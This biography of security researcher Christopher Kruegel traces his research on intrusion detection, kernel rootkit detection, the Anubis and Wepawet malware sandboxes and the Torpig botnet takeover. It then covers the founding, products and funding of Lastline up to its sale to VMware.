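# Christopher Kruegel: A Professional Biography

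## From TU Vienna to UC Santa Barbara, 1995–2007

Christopher Kruegel (Krügel in German) is a computer security researcher and a professor of computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). His homepage, *Christopher Kruegel*, lists malware analysis, network security and web security among his interests, and names him as a co-founder of Lastline, a security company that VMware bought in 2020. He trained at the Technical University of Vienna (TU Vienna) and has done almost all of his work with collaborators, most often Engin Kirda and Giovanni Vigna.

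Malware is software made to do harm, such as a virus, a worm or spyware. Security tools have traditionally caught it with signatures, which are fixed patterns of bytes or traffic that identify a known piece of malware or a known attack. Signatures are precise, but nobody can write one until someone has seen the attack. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It also raises false alarms, since plenty of unusual activity is harmless.

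Kruegel started with anomaly detection in networks and had moved to the analysis of programs by the mid-2000s. An analyst can examine a suspicious program's code without running it (static analysis) or run it and record what it does (dynamic analysis). For dynamic analysis, analysts usually run the program in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored computer environment. Static analysis can cover parts of a program that a given run never reaches, but malware authors can scramble their code to make it hard to read. Scrambling hinders dynamic analysis much less, though a single run shows only what the program did that time.

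### Student years in Vienna

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Kruegel began studying at TU Vienna in September 1995 and received his master's degree (Dipl.-Ing.) in June 2000 under Gerhard H. Schildt. His first publications were about building automation rather than security. He worked with Wolfgang Kastner on connecting the networks that control lights and heating in buildings to Java software, and his master's thesis in that field won a prize in 2000.

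In July 2000 he joined the university's Distributed Systems Group as a research assistant and started a doctorate under Mehdi Jazayeri, which he finished in June 2002. His thesis, *Network alertness* (Kruegel, 2002), concerns intrusion detection in very large company networks. An attack on such a network may leave evidence on many machines, but too little on any one of them to raise suspicion. In Kruegel's design, the machines combine this evidence into one picture of the attack. The German abstract describes the algorithm as a peer-to-peer process designed to handle the volume of data in a large network. The "alertness" in the title refers to how the system uses its findings. It sends them to the administrator as alarms and also feeds them back to the detectors, which adapt to data from suspicious sources.

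Kruegel's publication list shows that his long partnerships with Kirda and Vigna began in 2001 and 2002. TU Wien's *Engin Kirda* lists Kirda in the same Distributed Systems group as Kruegel. They first published together in June 2001, with Jazayeri and Clemens Kerer, on services that run on several kinds of device. By March 2002 they had also published a security paper with Thomas Toth, on anomaly detection tailored to individual network services. Vigna had earned his doctorate at the Politecnico di Milano and moved to the United States in the late 1990s, according to DEIB Community's *Giovanni Vigna*. His first paper with Kruegel, written with Fredrik Valeur and Richard Kemmerer, appeared in May 2002 and covered intrusion detection for high-speed networks. Kruegel was still a doctoral student in Vienna then. In October 2002 he moved to Santa Barbara as a postdoctoral researcher in the Reliable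 Software Group, where Vigna worked, and stayed until December 2003.

### Scoring web requests (2003)

The best-documented result of that stay is a detector for attacks on websites. At the time, Snort, a signature-based intrusion detector, devoted 868 of its 1,931 signatures to web attacks but had none for flaws in programs that a company had written for its own site. In *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, Kruegel and Vigna (2003) proposed learning each program's normal input from the web server's logs.

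A request to a web program usually carries parameters, such as a user name. The system sorts the logged requests by program and, in the published tests, used the first thousand requests to each program as training data. Six models then judge new requests. Four of them look at the value of a single parameter: its length, its mix of characters, its structure, and whether it comes from a small set of permitted values. The other two look at which parameters appear together and in what order. Each model m returns a probability p, close to 1 for ordinary input and close to 0 for strange input, and the system adds these up with weights w:

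anomaly score = Σ wₘ × (1 − pₘ)

Each parameter gets its own score, and so does the whole request. The alarm threshold is the highest score from training plus an adjustable margin, 10 percent by default. A single score above its threshold flags the entire request, so an attacker gains nothing by surrounding a malicious value with innocent ones.

For length, the model stores the mean μ and the variance σ² of the values in training. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that limits how often any quantity can stray far from its mean, whatever its distribution. For a value of length l this gives

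p = σ² / (l − μ)²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that user names on a login page average 8 characters with a variance of 4. A 12-character name gets p = 4/16 = 0.25, which adds 0.75 to its score. Suppose also that every weight is 1 and that this is the highest-scoring name in training, with the character model adding 0.25 and the other models adding nothing. The top training score is then 1.00 and the threshold is 1.10. A new 13-character name that also gets 0.25 from the character model scores 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, just under the threshold, and is accepted. If an attacker sends 208 characters of machine code in the same field, the length model returns 4/40,000, or 0.0001, the character and structure models return values at or near zero, and the score is about 3.

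Kruegel and Vigna chose Chebyshev's bound because it is loose and therefore flags only obvious outliers. Their character model uses the frequencies of characters, sorted from most to least common, regardless of which characters they are. In "passwd", the letter s makes up a third of the string and the other four letters a sixth each. The sorted frequencies in ordinary text also decline gradually. Padding in an attack makes one frequency much higher than the rest, while random-looking code makes them all nearly equal. Swapping one filler instruction for another, a standard way to evade signatures, still distorts the distribution.

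They tested the system on logs from UCSB, TU Vienna and Google, which ran the tool on its own premises for privacy reasons and mailed back the results. False alarms stayed below 0.07 percent of requests at all three, which meant about two a day in Vienna and 4,944 a day at Google. Kruegel and Vigna thought one or two full-time employees could sift Google's alarms by hand. To measure detection, they inserted eleven published exploits into the Vienna log and ran a separate test with Code Red, a worm that had spread through Microsoft web servers. The system caught all of them without retuning, though no single model did so alone. Three attacks on a directory program called WebWho had normal characters and structure, but the model for permitted values flagged them because the program ordinarily received only a few different values.

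A dozen attacks is a small sample, and the experiment assumed that the training logs contained no attacks. Kruegel and his co-authors later returned to the method's weak points. In *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks*, Robertson, Vigna and colleagues (2006) conceded that anomaly detectors are known for producing many false positives and give administrators little information about the type of attack. In *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data*, Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) addressed programs that receive too few requests to train a detector.

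### Judging a kernel module before it loads (2004)

Kruegel went back to TU Vienna in January 2004 as an assistant professor in the Automation Systems Group. He kept working with colleagues at Santa Barbara, and that December he published a paper on rootkits with Vigna and William Robertson, a doctoral student there.

A rootkit is a set of tools that an intruder installs after breaking into a computer, to hide the break-in from its users and administrators. Early rootkits replaced the programs that list running processes or network connections, and an administrator could detect this by checking whether the files had changed. In *Detecting Kernel-Level Rootkits Through Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004) set out to stop a newer kind that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system that serves requests from all other programs. Linux lets users extend its kernel with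 loadable modules, such as device drivers. A malicious module can overwrite entries in the system call table, which lists the address of the routine that answers each request, and so filter what every other program sees. No scanner on the machine can then be fully trusted, because it depends on the same kernel.

The method therefore checks a module before it loads, using static analysis of its binary code. Ordinary modules call kernel functions and seldom write directly to kernel memory, whereas a rootkit has to write there. The method therefore treats a module as a rootkit if it writes to a kernel address outside a list of permitted areas, or if it calculates an address from a forbidden kernel symbol, such as the name of the system call table, and then writes to that address. Reading such a symbol is allowed.

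The prototype translates the module's machine code into instructions, fills in the real kernel addresses and starts at the routine that would run on loading. It then simulates execution with placeholders for unknown values, a technique called symbolic execution. It marks any value derived from a forbidden symbol and every value calculated from it. The prototype follows both branches at a fork in the code and goes through a loop at most once, since the analysis might otherwise never end. In one example, the start-up routine of a small rootkit called all-root replaces the kernel function that reports which user owns a process, so that every process appears to belong to the all-powerful root user. The prototype detected the single write that does this, 50 bytes into the code, and blocked the module from loading.

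Kruegel and colleagues developed the method on two rootkits, knark and adore-ng, and then tested it on others they had not studied. It detected every one, though the paper's text gives a total of nine rootkits and its results table lists only eight. It raised no false alarms on the 985 legitimate modules of Fedora Core 1, a standard Linux distribution. Most modules took 10 milliseconds or less to check, and the slowest took 420.

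The clean result on 985 real modules is stronger evidence than the rootkit tests, because a sample of eight or nine rootkits shows little about how the method would handle rootkit writers who know its rules and try to get around them. Kruegel and his colleagues expected an arms race and described some ways to evade detection. A rootkit could search kernel memory for the table's known contents instead of using its name, or it could skip the module loader and write into the kernel through a special file, which administrators would have to close off separately. The prototype was an ordinary program outside the kernel, and real protection would have required building it into the loader.

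The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2021 from the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), where it had first appeared. ACSAC created the prize in 2019 for papers of "enduring significance and impact" (*Test of Time Awards*). Robertson (2021), in *ACSAC Test of Time Award for "Detecting Kernel-Level Rootkits Through Binary Analysis"*, recalled that almost nobody was seriously studying binary analysis at the time and that colleagues wondered why anyone would bother when source code is so much easier to work with. He said the key insight was that attackers can vary their machine code endlessly but have only a few ways to carry out a given malicious act. Robertson is not a neutral judge of his own paper. The threat has lasted, though, and *Detecting hidden kernel modules in memory snapshots* (2025) still describes loadable modules as the de facto delivery method for Linux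 kernel rootkits.

### The Vienna lab and the return to Santa Barbara

In 2005, Kruegel and Kirda founded a security research group at TU Vienna that became the International Secure Systems Lab. According to Kirda's page at Northeastern University, he co-founded the lab while on the Vienna faculty, whereas Computerworld's *Startup Lastline debuts with anti-malware appliance* credits Kirda, Kruegel and Vigna together. The difference may come from what each source means by the lab, which soon expanded beyond Vienna. According to iSecLab, it added the Eurécom institute on the French Riviera and UCSB in its first years, and Northeastern University in Boston in 2011. This expansion largely followed the founders, as Kirda moved from Vienna to Eurécom and then to Northeastern, and Kruegel moved to UCSB.

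In Vienna, Kruegel taught an introductory computing course to about 600 students a year, as well as much smaller classes on internet security. His research was shifting from network traffic to malware. He supervised Ulrich Bayer's 2005 master's thesis on TTAnalyze, a tool that grew into the public malware-analysis service Anubis. The Austrian Science Fund also gave him €127,000 for a project on binary analysis.

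He completed his habilitation in September 2006 with a thesis entitled "Malicious Code Analysis". The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate in the German-speaking university system, earned through further research and a colloquium. It brings the right to teach independently and the title Privatdozent, which TU Wien's *Christopher Krügel* still shows before his name. Kruegel describes the habilitation as comparable to tenure in the United States, but he remained an assistant professor in Vienna for another year.

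In October 2007 Kruegel moved to UCSB, again as an assistant professor but now also holding the Eugene Aas Chair in Computer Science. In vpnMentor's *Lastline Keeping Everyone Safe in a Bigger Sandbox*, a Lastline founder whose career dates match Kruegel's says he had always expected to end up in Vienna, but he liked the American university system and "jumped at the opportunity" to go back.

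## Anubis, Wepawet and the study of live malware, 2006–2016

When Kruegel moved to Santa Barbara in October 2007, the Vienna lab's sandbox, Anubis, was already accepting suspicious Windows programs from the public. About a year later he and his colleagues at UCSB opened a second service, Wepawet, for suspicious web pages. Both services also gave the researchers a steady supply of live malware to study.

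Static analysis, which Kruegel had used against rootkits in 2004, worked poorly on much of this malware because criminals disguised their programs with packers. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores the original when someone runs it. An analyst who opens the packed file sees only that routine and a block of scrambled data. Some malware also rewrites its own instructions as it runs. In *ANUBIS*, a 2009 slide presentation, Bayer put a thorough manual analysis at more than 72 hours even for undisguised code, while anti-virus companies were receiving tens of thousands of new samples a day. But a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do harm, and a sandbox can record what it does from then on.

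### From TTAnalyze to Anubis

Ikarus, a Viennese anti-virus company, funded Ulrich Bayer's master's thesis on TTAnalyze, the forerunner of Anubis. The university library's record of Bayer's *TTAnalyze* (2005) lists Kirda as the adviser, and Kruegel presumably shared the supervision. Bayer, Kruegel and Kirda presented the tool in April 2006 at the annual conference of the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR). It ran a suspicious program from the command line and listed the program's actions on an HTML page. In a journal article the same year, Bayer, Moser and colleagues stressed that the tool used an unmodified copy of Windows, so programs behaved much as they would on a real PC.

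Turning this tool into a public service required databases, a website and a bank of servers. In his doctoral thesis under Kirda and Kruegel, *Large-Scale Dynamic Malware Analysis*, Bayer (2009) calls Anubis mainly his own work but credits 16 other contributors. His slides list him and Florian Nentwich of Ikarus as the main developers, and Kirda and Kruegel as scientific advisers. Ikarus distributed a commercial version and used Anubis in-house to presort malware.

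### One sample's path through Anubis

A user uploaded a file through the website. If Anubis had already analysed an identical file, the user got the old report. Otherwise the web server stored the file and added a job to a queue, and one of several worker machines picked it up. The worker ran the program in an emulated PC, a complete computer imitated in software, with an ordinary copy of Windows XP installed.

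Anubis monitored the program from outside the emulated PC and recorded its network traffic and its system calls, such as requests to open a file, change a setting or start another program. Since malware in a sandbox can still attack other people's computers, Anubis diverted most of the traffic to a "victim server" in the lab. The server accepted outgoing spam without delivering it and imitated the services that worms commonly attack.

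The run ended when all the program's processes had stopped or four minutes had passed. Anubis then reported which files, Windows settings, processes and services the program had touched and which network connections it had made. The report began with a short summary, but interpreting the details took an expert.

Anubis could also follow a piece of data through a program, a technique called tainting. Bayer's slides illustrate it with a program that reads a clock value from Windows, puts the value between "c:\" and ".exe", and creates a file with that name. The emulator labels the bytes of the clock value when the program reads them and copies the label whenever the program copies the bytes, so the file name carries the clock's label. An ordinary log of two runs would show two unrelated names, say 48213.exe and 90577.exe. From the label, an analyst can tell that the program makes up a new name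 each time, and can treat the two runs as the same behaviour.

### Counting families instead of samples

Anubis identified each sample by a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Changing one byte produces a different hash, and polymorphic malware changes its file each time it copies itself, so a single worm could fill the collection with thousands of supposedly different samples.

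In *A View on Current Malware Behaviors* (2009), Bayer, Habibi and colleagues measured how much polymorphic copies distorted malware statistics. They took 901,294 unique samples, submitted from more than 120 countries between February 2007 and the end of 2008, and calculated many of their figures twice, once by sample and once by cluster, a group of samples that behaved alike. One file created by the polymorphic worm Allaple appeared in 4.49 percent of samples but only 0.54 percent of clusters. The number of samples using the web protocol HTTP seemed to be rising, but the number of clusters using it stayed roughly flat, so the apparent trend probably came from polymorphic copies. The counting method made little difference for more general behaviors, such as creating a file, which about 70 percent of both samples and clusters did.

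The study also described what malware did once it was on a computer. A third of the samples switched off the Windows firewall, and slightly more set themselves to run whenever the computer started. About 1.7 percent displayed a fake error message about a missing file, probably so that a user who had double-clicked on the program would not wonder why nothing happened. The bots among the samples, programs that join a botnet, received more than 13,000 real commands from their controllers while Anubis was running them, and 88 percent of those commands were to download something.

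Twenty large contributors had supplied 89 percent of the submissions, so the percentages depend heavily on what those contributors collected, although Bayer and colleagues considered the collection comprehensive and diverse. The collection also included harmless files, since some people uploaded ordinary programs just to see how Anubis would respond.

The clusters came from a method that Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues had developed with Kruegel and Kirda and described in *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* (2009). The method first converts the record of each run into a behavioural profile, which lists the files, settings and network connections that a program used, what it did with them, and how it used input such as the clock value. Two programs that reach the same result through different system calls can therefore have similar profiles. The method then turns each profile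 into a set of features and groups samples with similar sets.

On 7 June 2009 Anubis clustered 683,791 samples. Comparing every sample with every other would have taken too long, because that many samples form about 234 billion pairs. The method avoids most of these comparisons with locality-sensitive hashing, which is likely to give similar sets the same hash value, and compares only samples with a value in common. The run took 5 hours and 38 minutes and produced 74,526 clusters, with an average of about nine samples each. These clusters only approximate malware families, because the method required very close similarity, and Allaple alone made up several of the largest clusters.

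Grouping samples saved analysts a lot of reading. Egele, Scholte, Kirda and Kruegel pointed out in *A survey on automated dynamic malware-analysis techniques and tools* (2012) that people still wrote most signatures by hand and needed to know which samples were new threats and which were variants of old ones. Bayer, Kruegel and Kirda also used the profiles to save computing time. After running a program briefly, their prototype checked whether it was behaving almost exactly like one already in the database, and if so returned the existing report. In a test on 10,922 randomly chosen files, the prototype avoided a full analysis for about a quarter of them.

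### What a four-minute run misses

Some malware does nothing until the user visits a particular website, and some disables itself after a certain date. Mebroot, a rootkit, waited about 20 minutes before infecting a computer, so the four-minute runs in Anubis produced empty reports.

Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and quit if it is. Data tracking let Anubis detect some of these checks, such as a program comparing the computer's name with a value known to identify Anubis. Bayer, Habibi and colleagues found published checks of this kind in 99 of 330,088 programs, or 0.03 percent. The true figure must be higher, since Anubis could not detect checks that exploit small differences between a real processor and an emulated one. For an upper limit, they counted every program that did very little in the sandbox, which came to 12.45 percent. Many of these programs did little for reasons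 other than evasion, such as an installer waiting for someone to click. The upper limit is about 400 times the lower one, so the study left the extent of evasion largely unknown.

The group had already addressed hidden behaviour in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (2007), in which Moser, Kruegel and Kirda described a system that follows more than one route through a program. Suppose a program reads the date and deletes files only on the first of May. On any other day, an ordinary sandbox run takes the harmless branch and the report looks clean. The multiple-path system also explores the other branch and reports both the deletion and the condition that triggers it. Moser and colleagues found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on what they read from their surroundings.

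The drawback is that each fork can double the number of paths, so 20 independent forks could lead to more than a million. In *Analyzing malicious code and infrastructure*, Moser (2009) presented the approach as an extension to existing dynamic tools. Bayer's slides from the same year still list the single execution path as one of Anubis's limits.

### Wepawet and malicious web pages

Wepawet dealt with drive-by downloads, attacks that can infect a computer when its user opens a web page. Typically, criminals break into a legitimate website and add a line that loads a script from their own server. The script, usually in JavaScript, checks which browser the visitor has and tries to exploit flaws in the browser or its plugins. If one attempt works, the browser downloads and runs malware. Attackers scramble these scripts for the same reason they pack Windows programs.

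*Detection and Analysis of Drive-by-Download Attacks and Malicious JavaScript Code* (Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, 2010) describes JSAND, the tool behind the Wepawet service. JSAND opens a page in an emulated browser and scores ten features of the page's behavior. Several of its models, including those for length, character mix and permitted values, came from Kruegel and Vigna's 2003 detector for attacks on websites. JSAND learns from ordinary pages and flags any page whose total score is more than 20 percent above the highest score in a set of harmless pages.

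| Stage of the attack | What JSAND scores | Share of the score on known malicious samples |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection and disguise | Number and targets of redirections; differences between the pages sent to two types of browser | 0.3% |
| Unscrambling | Ratio of text strings defined to strings used; how often the script runs code it has just generated; length of that code | 2.7% |
| Preparing memory | Amount of memory filled through text operations; strings that look like machine code | 9% |
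| Exploit | Number of plugins loaded; values passed to them; order of the calls | 88% |

JSAND acted as if it had every plugin that a page requested. A rival tool, Capture-HPC, used a real browser and monitored the computer for changes, so it could miss an attack on a plugin that the computer didn't have. JSAND also ran any functions that a script had defined but not used, which sometimes exposed an attack that would otherwise run only after a mouse click. This technique was related to the multiple-path method but much simpler.

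In tests on 823 known malicious samples, JSAND missed two. ClamAV, an open-source, signature-based virus scanner, missed 81 percent. Capture-HPC missed 5 percent of the 598 samples the researchers could test it on. The comparison somewhat favors JSAND, because 341 of the malicious samples were pages it had already flagged when users submitted them to Wepawet. But both misses were among the other 482 samples, a miss rate of 0.4 percent. JSAND also raised few false alarms. It flagged 137 of 115,706 pages collected from the web, and manual checks confirmed 122 of them as attacks.

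A further test on 16,894 pages submitted by users is harder to interpret. Capture-HPC found 285 malicious pages, of which JSAND missed 25, mostly because its emulated browser differed in small ways from Internet Explorer. JSAND also flagged 8,454 pages that Capture-HPC had not flagged. Cova and colleagues examined 100 of these at random and described common reasons for the disagreement, such as attacks that failed, but did not say how many of the 100 were false alarms.

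Analysts still found the service useful. In October 2009 it had 10,598 visitors, who submitted 37,547 samples. That month it detected drive-by downloads on 409 domains that Google's list of dangerous sites did not yet include.

### Ten days in control of Torpig (2009)

Mebroot, the rootkit that left Anubis with empty reports, spread through drive-by downloads. It mainly installed other malware, in particular Torpig, which stole passwords and financial data. Torpig attached itself to browsers and email programs, copied what users typed or had saved, and sent the data to a command-and-control server every 20 minutes. It could also insert a fake form into a bank's real web page while the browser still showed the correct address and a padlock.

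To find its server, each infected computer calculated a new domain name every week from the current date. It tried the name with .com, then .net, then .biz, and switched to a daily name if none worked. This made the botnet hard to shut down, because the criminals could move to the next name. But all the computers calculated the same names, so anyone who had worked out the algorithm could predict them, and the criminals had not registered them all in advance.

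A UCSB team that included Kruegel, Vigna and Kemmerer took advantage of this (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). They registered the .com and .net names for three weeks starting on 25 January 2009 and set up their own server. The infected computers accepted it as genuine and began sending it stolen data. On 4 February the criminals used Mebroot to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different algorithm, which ended the takeover after ten days.

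By then 1,247,642 internet addresses had contacted the server. Other researchers often estimated the size of a botnet by counting addresses, but internet providers reassign them frequently, and one infected computer changed its address 694 times during the ten days. Torpig also sent an identifier that it usually derived from the computer's hard disk. The team used this and other details to count 182,800 infected computers, after excluding 114 machines that seemed to belong to researchers or other curious outsiders. The address count was almost seven times as high. Over a single hour, though, the two counts differed by only 1.3 percent on average, so addresses give a fair estimate of how many infected computers are online at once.

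The stolen data included 1,660 payment card numbers and login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) valued the cards and accounts at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range was wide because estimates of black-market prices varied. To test password strength, they ran a standard cracking program on 173,686 stolen passwords and recovered more than 40 percent of them within 75 minutes.

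The team was handling the private data of people who did not know their computers were infected. It adopted two rules from earlier work on research ethics: to minimise harm to victims, and to collect enough information to notify them. Its server acknowledged each delivery and sent no further instructions. The team decided against telling Torpig to uninstall itself because it could not predict the effects on victims' computers. It gave information to internet providers and law enforcement, including the FBI, and banks were able to secure compromised accounts. The researchers had not expected to do research on human subjects, and sought approval from the university's ethics board only after they realised they were collecting personal data.

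The takeover did little lasting damage to the botnet. In November 2009 about 50,000 infected computers were online at any one time, roughly as many as during the experiment. Other criminals had already found a defence against this kind of takeover by making newer versions of the Conficker worm generate 50,000 domain names a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering them all would cost at least $91 million a year.

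### The end of the public services

Anubis and Wepawet both closed in January 2016, according to AlternativeTo's software directory entry *Anubis Malware Analysis*, which gives no reason for the closure. The entry adds that the makers of the two services created Lastline, a company that sold malware analysis. Lastline was already several years old when the services closed.

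## Lastline and the sale to VMware, 2009–2020

Lastline grew out of the free malware-analysis services that Kruegel, Vigna and Kirda had built. Kirda told HostingAdvice that people kept asking the three to sell their tools. In *Ideas to Innovation*, a set of slides on turning research into a product, Vigna says that Anubis and Wepawet had given them free testing by outsiders, a large stock of data and practice in running a big system. His list of the founding team also includes seven younger researchers from Santa Barbara and Vienna, among them Marco Cova, who had worked on Wepawet, and Brett Stone-Gross, who had worked on the Torpig takeover. SBA Research's *New chairman for the SBA Scientific Advisory Board* traces the company back further, to Bayer's master's thesis.

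Sources disagree about when the company began. David Talbot in MIT Technology Review and Ellen Messmer in Network World give 2009. UC Santa Barbara's technology office gives 2010, while Dark Reading's *Malware Analysis Researchers Announce New Startup* (2012) and Xconomy's *Lastline Obtains $10,000,000 New Financing Round* (2013) give 2011. No incorporation record has been found. Lastline's researchers were already shutting down criminals' servers in August 2010, so the work began before 2011. The company may instead have first raised outside money that year. Vigna's slides list "No Money" for 2009 and $900,000 from private investors for 2011.

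### Blocking the control server

Kruegel explained Lastline's first product in an interview with Andrea Estrada (2010), in *Technology Developed by UCSB Computer Scientist Advances Internet Security*. Anti-virus companies struggled to write signatures as fast as criminals' mutation engines produced new versions of the same program. "We give up on trying to defend the machine," Kruegel said. Lastline's software would instead block the connection between the infected computer and its command-and-control server, so that the malware could neither receive orders nor send out stolen data. Vigna calls this a "reverse firewall" in his slides. The approach suits bots, but it does not stop malware that needs no orders, such as a program that deletes files on a set date.

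To block control traffic, the software first has to recognise it among other network traffic. Kruegel's group learned what it looks like by analysing malware, tens of thousands of samples a day according to Talbot. *Automatically Generating Models for Botnet Detection* (Wurzinger, Bilge et al., 2009), which Kruegel and Kirda co-authored, describes one way to do this. The researchers ran each bot for several days with a live internet connection so that it would receive real commands. Since nobody knew in advance what the commands looked like, the method starts from the bot's response. An idle bot produces little traffic, so if traffic suddenly jumps because the bot has begun sending spam or scanning for victims, a command probably arrived just before.

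To find the jumps, the system divides the recording into 50-second intervals and describes each one with eight numbers, such as how many packets the bot sent or received and how many addresses it contacted. It scales each number to lie between 0 and 1. At every interval it averages the five intervals before and the five after, and calculates the distance between the two averages:

d = √( Σ (beforeᵢ − afterᵢ)² )

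The method allows for a drift of 0.04 in each of the eight numbers, which is a distance of √(8 × 0.04²), or about 0.11. It adds up any excess over that distance and reports a change when the total passes 0.25. In an invented example, if a scan raises three of the numbers from 0 to 0.5, the distance is √(3 × 0.5²), or about 0.87, so one such interval triggers a report.

The system then takes 90 seconds of traffic around each change, groups the extracts that led to similar responses, and looks for text shared within each group, which is often the command itself. The finished detector raises an alarm only if a known command reaches a computer and the computer then responds as expected. For example, the command ".advscan" makes a bot start scanning, so the computer should then open many new connections. Wurzinger and colleagues built models for 18 families of bots and reported few false alarms.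 Sixteen of those families received their commands over IRC, an old internet chat system, so the test provides less evidence about bots that use the web.

Web traffic is harder to sort because bots also visit ordinary sites to check the time or test their connection, and some open junk connections to hide the real ones. In *JACKSTRAWS* (2011), Jacob, Hund and colleagues examined 593,012 connections that a security company had recorded while running malware. The company's signatures marked 18.5 percent of them as control traffic and 11.7 percent as harmless, and could not classify the rest.

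Jacob and his co-authors, who included Kruegel, therefore looked at what the bot did with the data. Their system extended Anubis to record the system calls associated with each network connection and the flow of data between them. A bot might read the Windows serial number and send it out, or download a file and then run it. Such patterns remain visible inside the sandbox even when the bot encrypts its traffic. The system found 9,464 control connections that the company's signatures had missed, improving their coverage by 60 percent. It wrongly flagged less than 0.2 percent of harmless traffic. In a later paper, *Extracting Probable Command and Control Signatures for Detecting Botnets* (2014), Zand, Vigna, Kruegel and colleagues drew signatures from more than 1.4 million malware runs.

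### The Pushdo takedown and the TR35 award (2010)

Kruegel told Estrada that criminals would find it far harder to rebuild their control servers elsewhere than to mutate a piece of malware. Two months earlier, Lastline's researchers had done something close to testing this claim on Pushdo, also known as Cutwail, a botnet that had been sending more than 10 percent of the world's junk e-mail. According to Krebs on Security (2010), the researchers identified 30 control servers at eight hosting providers, contacted the providers and got nearly 20 of the servers taken offline.

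Thorsten Holz of Lastline told Dark Reading (*Major Disruption of Pushdo Botnet Wasn't The Original Goal*, 2010) that the group mainly wanted data from the servers for a research project and was surprised by how well the takedown worked. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks estimated that it cut the botnet's spam by 80 percent. But Stewart said the operators could easily set up new servers, and Holz expected the botnet to recover. They were right, since *Master of Puppets* (2015) counts Cutwail among the world's largest spam botnets from 2007 to 2012. *The Underground Economy of Spam* draws on access to 16 Cutwail servers, 13 of them control servers, that researchers obtained in the same month as the takedown.

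Kruegel's comparison probably still holds, because a mutation engine makes new files automatically, whereas a new server at least needs a new host. But the Pushdo case suggests that the advantage is temporary, so a product that blocks known servers has to keep finding new ones.

On 25 August 2010, two days before the Krebs report, UCSB announced that Kruegel had made the TR35, MIT Technology Review's annual list of 35 innovators under 35. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Prof. Christopher Kruegel is Recognized as One of the World’s Top Innovators* (2010), the judges and editors chose from more than 300 nominees and honoured his work against malicious code and botnets. Talbot's citation describes the technique Lastline was trying to sell. The award goes to individuals, but Talbot credits the malware analysis to Kruegel's research group, and Estrada names Vigna and Kirda as his partners.

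### From reverse firewall to sandbox

According to Vigna's slides, the reverse firewall did not find enough customers, or customers did not use it correctly. Lastline switched to Previct, a product for large organisations that combined analysis of traffic, files and web pages. It launched Previct in November 2012, when it had about two dozen employees. Previct inspected traffic in both directions. Kruegel told Dark Reading that it could detect a drive-by attack against a user or, if the attack succeeded, the incoming malware. Previct also looked for control traffic, but Lastline no longer assumed that the machine would be infected.

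Lastline's main selling point became its sandbox, which Kruegel presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2014. *Full System Emulation*, his paper for that talk, begins with the weakness of sandboxes that record only system calls or similar requests to Windows. Such a sandbox can record that a program has read a file, but not what the program does with the contents before its next request.

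A sandbox that uses virtualisation runs the suspicious program directly on the real processor. This is fast, but the monitoring software regains control only at certain points, such as system calls, so what the program does between them is hard to observe. Lastline's sandbox, like Anubis, instead ran malware in an emulated PC with a real copy of Windows. Every instruction passed through the emulated processor, so the sandbox could examine all of them.

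Another option is to imitate Windows itself. Kruegel thought this impractical because Windows has tens of thousands of functions, and malware can call an obscure one to check whether it behaves properly. A processor has only hundreds of instructions, which are well documented and rarely change.

By 2014 more malware was trying to avoid analysis, and Kruegel argued that monitoring every instruction was the best way to counter this. One sample checked the computer's disk name for "QEMU", a widely used emulator. A sandbox that monitors system calls can return a false disk name, but only after its developers have learned of the trick. A sandbox that monitors every instruction can detect the comparison with "QEMU" and apply the multiple-path method from 2007, which works even for previously unknown checks.

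Other malware wastes time in a pointless loop. Suppose, hypothetically, that a loop takes 5 seconds on a victim's computer but runs 100 times more slowly in a sandbox that logs every step. The loop would then last more than eight minutes, and a sandbox that stopped after four would miss anything the program did afterwards. Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel had published a countermeasure in 2011. When a program makes too little progress, their system searches for the loop responsible and turns off detailed logging there. If that doesn't help, it forces the program out of the loop. If the program later needs a value that the loop would have changed, the system calculates it then.

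Full emulation has drawbacks. The sandbox monitors instructions and bytes of memory, and its developers need detailed knowledge of Windows to turn these into a list of files, processes and network connections. Emulation is also slow unless the sandbox limits close analysis to the suspicious program and translates its instructions into a faster form. Kruegel wrote that such measures could make emulation almost as fast as running a program normally, but he was promoting his own company's product and gave no measurements.

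Later performance figures also came from the companies. In *VMware Announces Intent to Acquire Lastline*, Gillis (2020) wrote for VMware that Lastline detected twice as many malicious files as a signature-based system, ran more than 5 million samples a day and protected more than 20 million users. The announcement does not name the signature-based system or describe the test.

### Funding and Kruegel's roles

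Lastline raised money in five main steps. Vigna's slides list the first four and what each made possible, and Lastline announced the fifth in July 2017.

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0.9 million from private ("angel") investors | Salaries, including a chief executive's |
| 2012 | $2.8 million as a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares | Time to wait for a good moment to raise more |
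| 2013 | $10 million | A sales force |
| 2014 | $10 million | Growth |
| 2017 | $28.5 million | More sales, marketing and development |

Redpoint Ventures and e.ventures led the 2013 round, according to Lastline, and Thomvest Ventures led the one in 2017. The five amounts add up to $52.2 million, which matches the total in ITPro's *VMware ‘prepares to cut jobs’ after snapping up Lastline*.

Kruegel was Lastline's chief executive twice. CRN's *Network Security Startup Lastline Names Former Cisco, Aruba Exec John DiLullo CEO* dates his first term to 2009–2012 but also says the company began in 2011. Kruegel's curriculum vitae lists no Lastline post before February 2012, when he became chief scientist. Jens Andreassen was chief executive by that November, when Previct came out.

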